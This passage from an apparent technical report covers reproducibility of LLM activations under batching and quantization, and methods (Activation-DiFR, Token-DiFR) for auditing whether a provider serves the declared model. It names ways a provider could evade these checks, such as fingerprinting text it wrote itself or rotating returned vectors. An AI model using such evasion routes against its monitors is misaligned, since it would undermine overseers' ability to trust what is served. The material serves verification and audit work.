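| Xin and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B, one GPU | SGLang | 1.39 to 1.49 times |
| Gond and colleagues, 11 requests | SGLang | 2.2 times |
| Xin and colleagues, two larger models on four GPUs | SGLang | 1.59 to 6.34 times |
| Xin and colleagues, two larger models on four GPUs | vLLM | 2.83 to 10.3 times |

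The highest figures overstate how much the kernels slow inference, because Xin and colleagues chose loads that the normal engine could just handle, so requests to the slower engine sometimes waited in an ever-growing queue. A single decode step in SGLang took 1.36 to 2 times as long on the multi-GPU systems they tested. That slowdown matters little for one interpretability experiment, but a company that serves millions of users would need up to twice as many GPUs, or more with vLLM.

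Several groups have found faster methods than batch-invariant kernels, and they differ in ways that matter to someone who saves activations. Xin and colleagues' Detent keeps the fast kernels but fixes the few values that make the engine's choice of kernel depend on the batch. Once Detent was tuned for the expected traffic, latency was about 10 percent above normal. *CoRun* runs each prompt's prefill alone and pads every decode batch to the same size. In one test, a decode step took 19.4 ms normally, 32.6 ms with CoRun and 88.4 ms with batch-invariant kernels.

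*BlockLock* (Qi, Reviriego and colleagues, 2026) fixes the shape of the batch for requests that need protection, with a reported speed about 2.2 times that of vLLM's batch-invariant mode. A fixed shape isn't always enough, because on an H100, NVIDIA's cuDNN attention kernel gave different results across repeated runs of the same prompt alone. In one case a token's score changed from 24.625 to 24.5, which was enough to change the text. Switching that kernel off made the runs identical. This is an exception to Cankaya's finding that runs with fixed settings repeat exactly. A researcher can check for it by running one prompt ten times on an idle machine.

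LLM-42, a system by Gond and colleagues, generates text with the normal fast kernels, then rechecks it in fixed-size windows. If the tokens differ, it goes back to the last one that matched. This guarantees repeatable text, but activations from the fast pass can still vary between runs, so a hook should save the vectors from the checking pass.

### Whether the modes do what they promise

In the student report *Batch-invariance*, Yang, In and Zhang (December 2025) tested the code change that first brought the batch-invariance feature to vLLM. They sent 1,000 copies of a prompt at once and counted the different replies. None of the five small models they tried was batch-invariant. An FP8 version of Qwen3-4B gave 6, 58 or 632 different replies, depending on the prompt. Qwen3-0.6B gave between 3 and 17, and Qwen3-1.7B between 2 and 7.

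The students used two gaming GPUs and never tested Qwen3-8B, the model on which the developer had reported success, so they did not refute the developer's claim. The vLLM project has also since rewritten much of the feature. The students' more lasting finding is that longer replies, larger batches and more copies all made variation easier to find, so an engine can pass a short test even if its output still depends on the batch.

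Comparing output text is also an insensitive test, because small numerical differences change the text only when two tokens nearly tie. *Vosti* instead compares every bit of the model's output scores, using 2026 versions of vLLM and SGLang. The table shows how many pairs of score vectors matched exactly when only one condition changed. FA3 is FlashAttention 3, and Triton is a backend written in the GPU programming language of the same name.

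| Model | Engine and backend | Batch | Chunk size | Decode or prefill | Cached prefix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | vLLM, normal mode | 177/296 | 49/90 | 53/384 | 3/14 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | vLLM, batch-invariant, FA3 or Triton | 296/296 | 90/90 | 384/384 | 14/14 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | SGLang, deterministic, FA3 | 296/296 | 90/90 | 384/384 | 14/14 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | SGLang, deterministic, Triton | 296/296 | 90/90 | 3/384 | 13/14 |
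| Gemma 3 4B | vLLM, batch-invariant, Triton | 242/296 | 0/90 | 192/384 | 13/14 |
| Gemma 3 4B | SGLang, deterministic, FA3 | 206/296 | 70/90 | 5/384 | 10/14 |

Three of the four deterministic setups matched every time on Llama 3.1 8B, but all four had mismatches in every column on Gemma 3 4B. vLLM's list of tested models includes Gemma 2 but not Gemma 3, so the mismatches don't contradict vLLM's claims. However, an operator who turned on the mode for Gemma 3 would get no warning from the setting itself.

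The fourth row also shows that batch invariance can hold even when decode and prefill produce different results. A researcher on that setup could repeat a live conversation exactly, but would get slightly different numbers by running the finished text back through prefill.

### What fp32 and recomputation restore

Batch-invariant kernels only make runs repeatable; they don't correct quantization error. If a 4-bit format rounds a weight of 0.02 to zero, a batch-invariant engine returns the same activation every time, but always without that weight's contribution.

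Running the engine in fp32 nearly eliminates batch differences and, unlike batch-invariant kernels, also brings the activations close to those of an fp32 research run. It is much slower than bf16, even with LayerCast. HEAL has about the same overhead as batch invariance, so it may be the better choice when accuracy matters more than bit-identical results.

Running a quantized model in fp32 calculates very precisely what that model does, but it can't recover the original weights. Using fp32 also changes the deployed computation, so fp32 activations don't show exactly what a bf16 server computed earlier.

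Recomputation does not require changing the server. The operator saves the exact tokens of a conversation, and the researcher later runs them through the model in a controlled setup. The operator should save token IDs, not just text, because a tokenizer may split the text differently the second time. The operator should also record any hidden system prompt and any steering vector that was active.

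This method takes little compute because prefill handles many tokens at once. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter et al., 2025), a study of how to verify inference, puts prefill throughput at three to five times that of decoding. At that rate, recomputing 1 percent of all conversations would add roughly 0.2 to 0.3 percent to the computing time.

The recomputed vectors are repeatable if the researcher fixes the batch and software, and they agree with the research run because they come from it. The researcher can also use familiar hooks, which make it easier to capture the right tensor. But the recomputed vectors are not the ones the model produced when it replied. In normal mode, only 53 of 384 decode results in the *Vosti* test matched prefill exactly. In Xin and colleagues' test, a training program that recomputed SGLang's replies matched 1.0 to 47.7 percent of the token probabilities. For a mixture-of-experts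 model, the researcher would also need to replay the recorded routes.

| Remedy | Repeatability | Agreement with an fp32 run of the published weights | Identity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch-invariant kernels | Yes, on tested models with the same hardware and software | No change | No change |
| fp32 on the server | Almost | Yes, if the server uses the published weights | No change |
| Recomputation in a research run | Yes, for the recomputed vectors | Yes, if the research run uses fp32 | Easier to get right |

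A monitoring team would probably leave the live server in its normal mode, save the tokens of every flagged conversation, and recompute the activations from them in a fixed setup before anyone acts on the flag. Reproducing the live activations exactly requires a batch-invariant engine that passes the decode-or-prefill test on the same model.

### Checking a provider that serves open weights

All of this assumes access to the server. Researchers often reach a model only through a provider's interface, and the provider may have quantized the model or made a mistake in serving it. If the weights are public, researchers can run the same model themselves and compare the outputs.

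Karvonen and colleagues' Activation-DiFR does this without sending whole activations. The provider and the verifier use a shared random seed to create the same matrix P, which projects an activation of D numbers onto k random directions. For an activation a on the provider's machine and â on the verifier's, they compute

f = Pa, f̂ = Pâ, d = ‖f − f̂‖.

The provider sends f with the reply. The verifier runs the reply through its own copy of the model, computes f̂ and measures the distance d between f and f̂.

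A random projection shrinks all distances by about the same factor, so large differences stay larger than small ones. If the rows of P are perpendicular and have length 1, the factor is about √(k/D), which is 0.044 for D = 4,096 and k = 8. If rounding moves an activation by a distance of 1 and quantization moves it by 10, the projected distances are about 0.044 and 0.44. Any single projection can be off by chance, so the verifier averages over several tokens.

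A provider who secretly ran a cheaper model would also have to run the right model to produce valid fingerprints, so the swap would save no money. But the method can't show that the right model wrote the text, because a provider could write any text, run the right model over it and send valid fingerprints.

Token-DiFR, from the same study, covers that gap and needs only the reply. Many engines choose a token by adding random noise gᵢ, scaled by the temperature T, to each token's score and taking the highest total:

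zᵢ = scoreᵢ + T · gᵢ.

If the verifier knows the seed, it can reproduce the random noise added to each token's score during sampling. Suppose "best" has a score of 5.0 and noise of 0.2, and "end" has a score of 4.6 and noise of 0.9. At temperature 1 the totals are 5.2 and 5.5, so an honest provider should return "end". If it returns "best", the penalty is the difference, 0.3. More than 98 percent of tokens match exactly between honest runs, so the verifier averages the penalty over hundreds or thousands of tokens. At temperature 0 there is no noise, so anyone with the weights can run the check without a seed.

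Karvonen and colleagues tested two 8-billion-parameter dense models and the mixture-of-experts model Qwen3-30B-A3B. The honest runs used different GPUs and different numbers of them. The table gives results for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest case. AUROC measures how well a method separates honest from altered runs. The strict version counts only thresholds that wrongly flag at most 1 percent of honest runs.

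| Method and tokens averaged | 4-bit weights: AUROC | 4-bit weights: strict | 8-bit KV cache: AUROC | 8-bit KV cache: strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation-DiFR, 1 | 0.991 | 0.666 | 0.921 | 0.512 |
| Activation-DiFR, 2 | 0.9997 | 0.985 | 0.951 | 0.571 |
| Activation-DiFR, 4 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.984 | 0.700 |
| Activation-DiFR, 16 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.998 |
| Token-DiFR, 300 | 0.999 | 0.977 | 0.922 | 0.587 |
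| Token-DiFR, 3,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.930 |
| Token-DiFR, 10,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Activations are therefore far more informative than text. Four tokens' worth of fingerprints did what took Token-DiFR somewhere between 300 and 1,000 tokens.

The strict columns are the ones to trust. Karvonen and colleagues also tested a provider that used the wrong random seed, which doesn't affect how the model computes activations. Activation-DiFR should have scored 0.5 on this test but scored about 0.85. The honest runs came from several types of GPU and the altered runs from only one, so the detector told them apart by GPU. On the strict measure, the same test scored 0.51. The flaw also inflates the headline result, an AUROC above 0.999 from two tokens, but four tokens were enough even on the strict measure.

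Fingerprints need little bandwidth. For Llama 3.1 8B, an average of 0.31 bytes per token was enough to detect an 8-bit cache with an AUROC of 0.999, while a full activation takes 8,192 bytes in bf16. When the provider ran Qwen3-30B-A3B on A100s and the verifier used H200s, reaching the same AUROC took 7.25 bytes per token, because honest runs differ more when the hardware is different.

In the appendix results for Qwen3-30B-A3B, an honest run in Hugging Face's code had an average Token-DiFR penalty of 0.06 against the vLLM reference, compared with 0.05 for a 4-bit copy of the model in vLLM. By this measure, switching from vLLM to the usual research software changed the model about as much as 4-bit weights did. Karvonen and colleagues left the Hugging Face runs out of their main results for this model because they differed so much. On the two dense models, the Hugging Face runs looked like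 other honest runs. This fits the evidence that expert routing enlarges small differences, but the study doesn't establish the cause. A real difference between the two programs is also possible.

A high score doesn't prove that a provider has quantized a model. In November 2025, Karvonen and colleagues sent 2,000 prompts at temperature 0 to five public providers of Llama 3.1 8B. Groq's replies were close to the bf16 reference, and SiliconFlow's matched the FP8 format it advertised. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra differed more, but Cerebras and DeepInfra were using an older chat template with a different system prompt, so the model received different text. The researchers have not tested either method on speculative decoding, though they sketch how a provider could record which tokens it accepted.

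### Why a closed model is different

Activation-DiFR compares f with f̂, and the verifier needs the weights to compute f̂. Someone studying a closed model receives f but has nothing to compare it with. With k = 8 and D = 4,096, f gives eight equations for 4,096 unknowns, so infinitely many activations would produce the same f. Token-DiFR also needs the weights, because the verifier must compute the model's scores. If the provider supplies the comparison values too, the check is not independent.

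Fingerprints could still help an outsider measure repeatability. If the provider keeps P fixed, the distance between the fingerprints of two identical requests shows roughly how much their activations differ. The provider doesn't have to reveal the whole vector, but the outsider can't tell from this distance whether either vector is right.

### Tests that need no weights

Suppose a provider of a closed model returns activations on request. A researcher can test some of their properties from outside.

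A researcher can check a served model by sending the same 200-token passage 50 times over a week, at busy and quiet hours, and saving the last token's activation at one layer each time. On a dense bf16 model, differences of about 1 percent between these activations would be normal batch noise. If the activations form two groups that are 10 percent apart, the provider may be running two different setups. If they all shift on one day and stay shifted, the provider has probably changed the model or the software.

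If a repeated request returns identical activations, the provider may have recomputed them or returned a stored answer. The researcher can add a different ending to the passage each time. In a model that reads from left to right, later text can affect earlier activations only through rounding, so the vector at token 200, for example, should stay nearly the same. If it changes a lot, the interface is probably returning the wrong token's activation.

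**From the final state to the scores.** A model computes its output scores from the last layer's normalized state h with a single matrix:

scores = Wh.

The outside researcher doesn't know W but can estimate it. With 4,096 entries in h, each token in the vocabulary has 4,096 unknown weights, so 10,000 positions from ordinary text are enough to fit them. The researcher then predicts the scores at new positions. If the provider returns log probabilities instead of scores, the researcher can use the difference between two tokens' log probabilities, which equals the difference between their scores. For a model with Llama's type of normalization, a state saved before that step also works once the researcher divides it by its root mean square, because the fit absorbs the normalization's learned weights. A few models apply another function to the scores, which the researcher would have to undo first.

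Errors of about 0.1 are harmless, because rounding the scores to bf16 can cause them. Errors of 2 or 3 would mean that h isn't the state that produced the scores. The interface may have returned a neighboring token's vector, one GPU's partial sum, or the MLP's output without the rest of the residual stream. The test covers only the last layer, and it can't detect a provider that rotates every vector in the same way, since the fit would find a rotated W. A provider may also refuse to return so many scores, because the fit reveals part of the model's weights.

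If the provider lets researchers change activations during a run, they can measure the noise with null patches, which write the same activations back unchanged, and then try a full patch from another prompt. If the output becomes that of the other prompt, the saved tensor contains everything the later layers use. This is the best outside test of whether a tensor saved from a middle layer really is that layer's activations.

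A 4-bit model would pass all of these tests. They can show that the activations are stable and came from the model that answered, but not that this model has the same weights as the one tested in the provider's published safety evaluation.

### What a provider would have to disclose

The provider has to supply the remaining facts. Each row of this table lists one of them and a mistake that an outside researcher could make without noticing if that fact were missing.

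| Fact to disclose | Failure it would expose |
|---|---|
| An identifier for the weights and software behind each reply | Results from before and after an update, mixed in one dataset |
| Formats of weights, activations and KV cache | SAE features or circuits that quantization has altered |
| Whether FP8 scales cover a token or the whole batch | Activations that depend on what other users wrote |
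| Engine, attention backend, GPU type and number of GPUs | Hardware differences that look like differences between prompts |
| Whether batch invariance is on, and tested for this model | Server load that moves a borderline verdict |
| The exact tensor, layer numbering and normalization | A plausible vector that is the wrong quantity |
| Whether a vector comes from decode, prefill or a later recomputation | A replay presented as the live computation |
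| Prefix caching and prompt chunking | Missing prompt tokens, or averages that depend on other users' traffic |
| Speculative decoding, and how the tool treats rejected tokens | Activations from text that the user never saw |
| Expert choices and capacity limits | An explanation that names experts the model didn't use |
| The full token sequence, including hidden instructions | A misread token position, or a probe applied to unknown text |
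| Which requests the tool skips under load | Feature frequencies from a biased sample |

Some of these, especially the hidden instructions, would reveal trade secrets, so a provider could give them to an auditor instead. An auditor with access to the weights could run Activation-DiFR on live traffic and publish only whether the served model matches the declared one. The auditor can also use the declared configuration to determine how much disagreement to tolerate.
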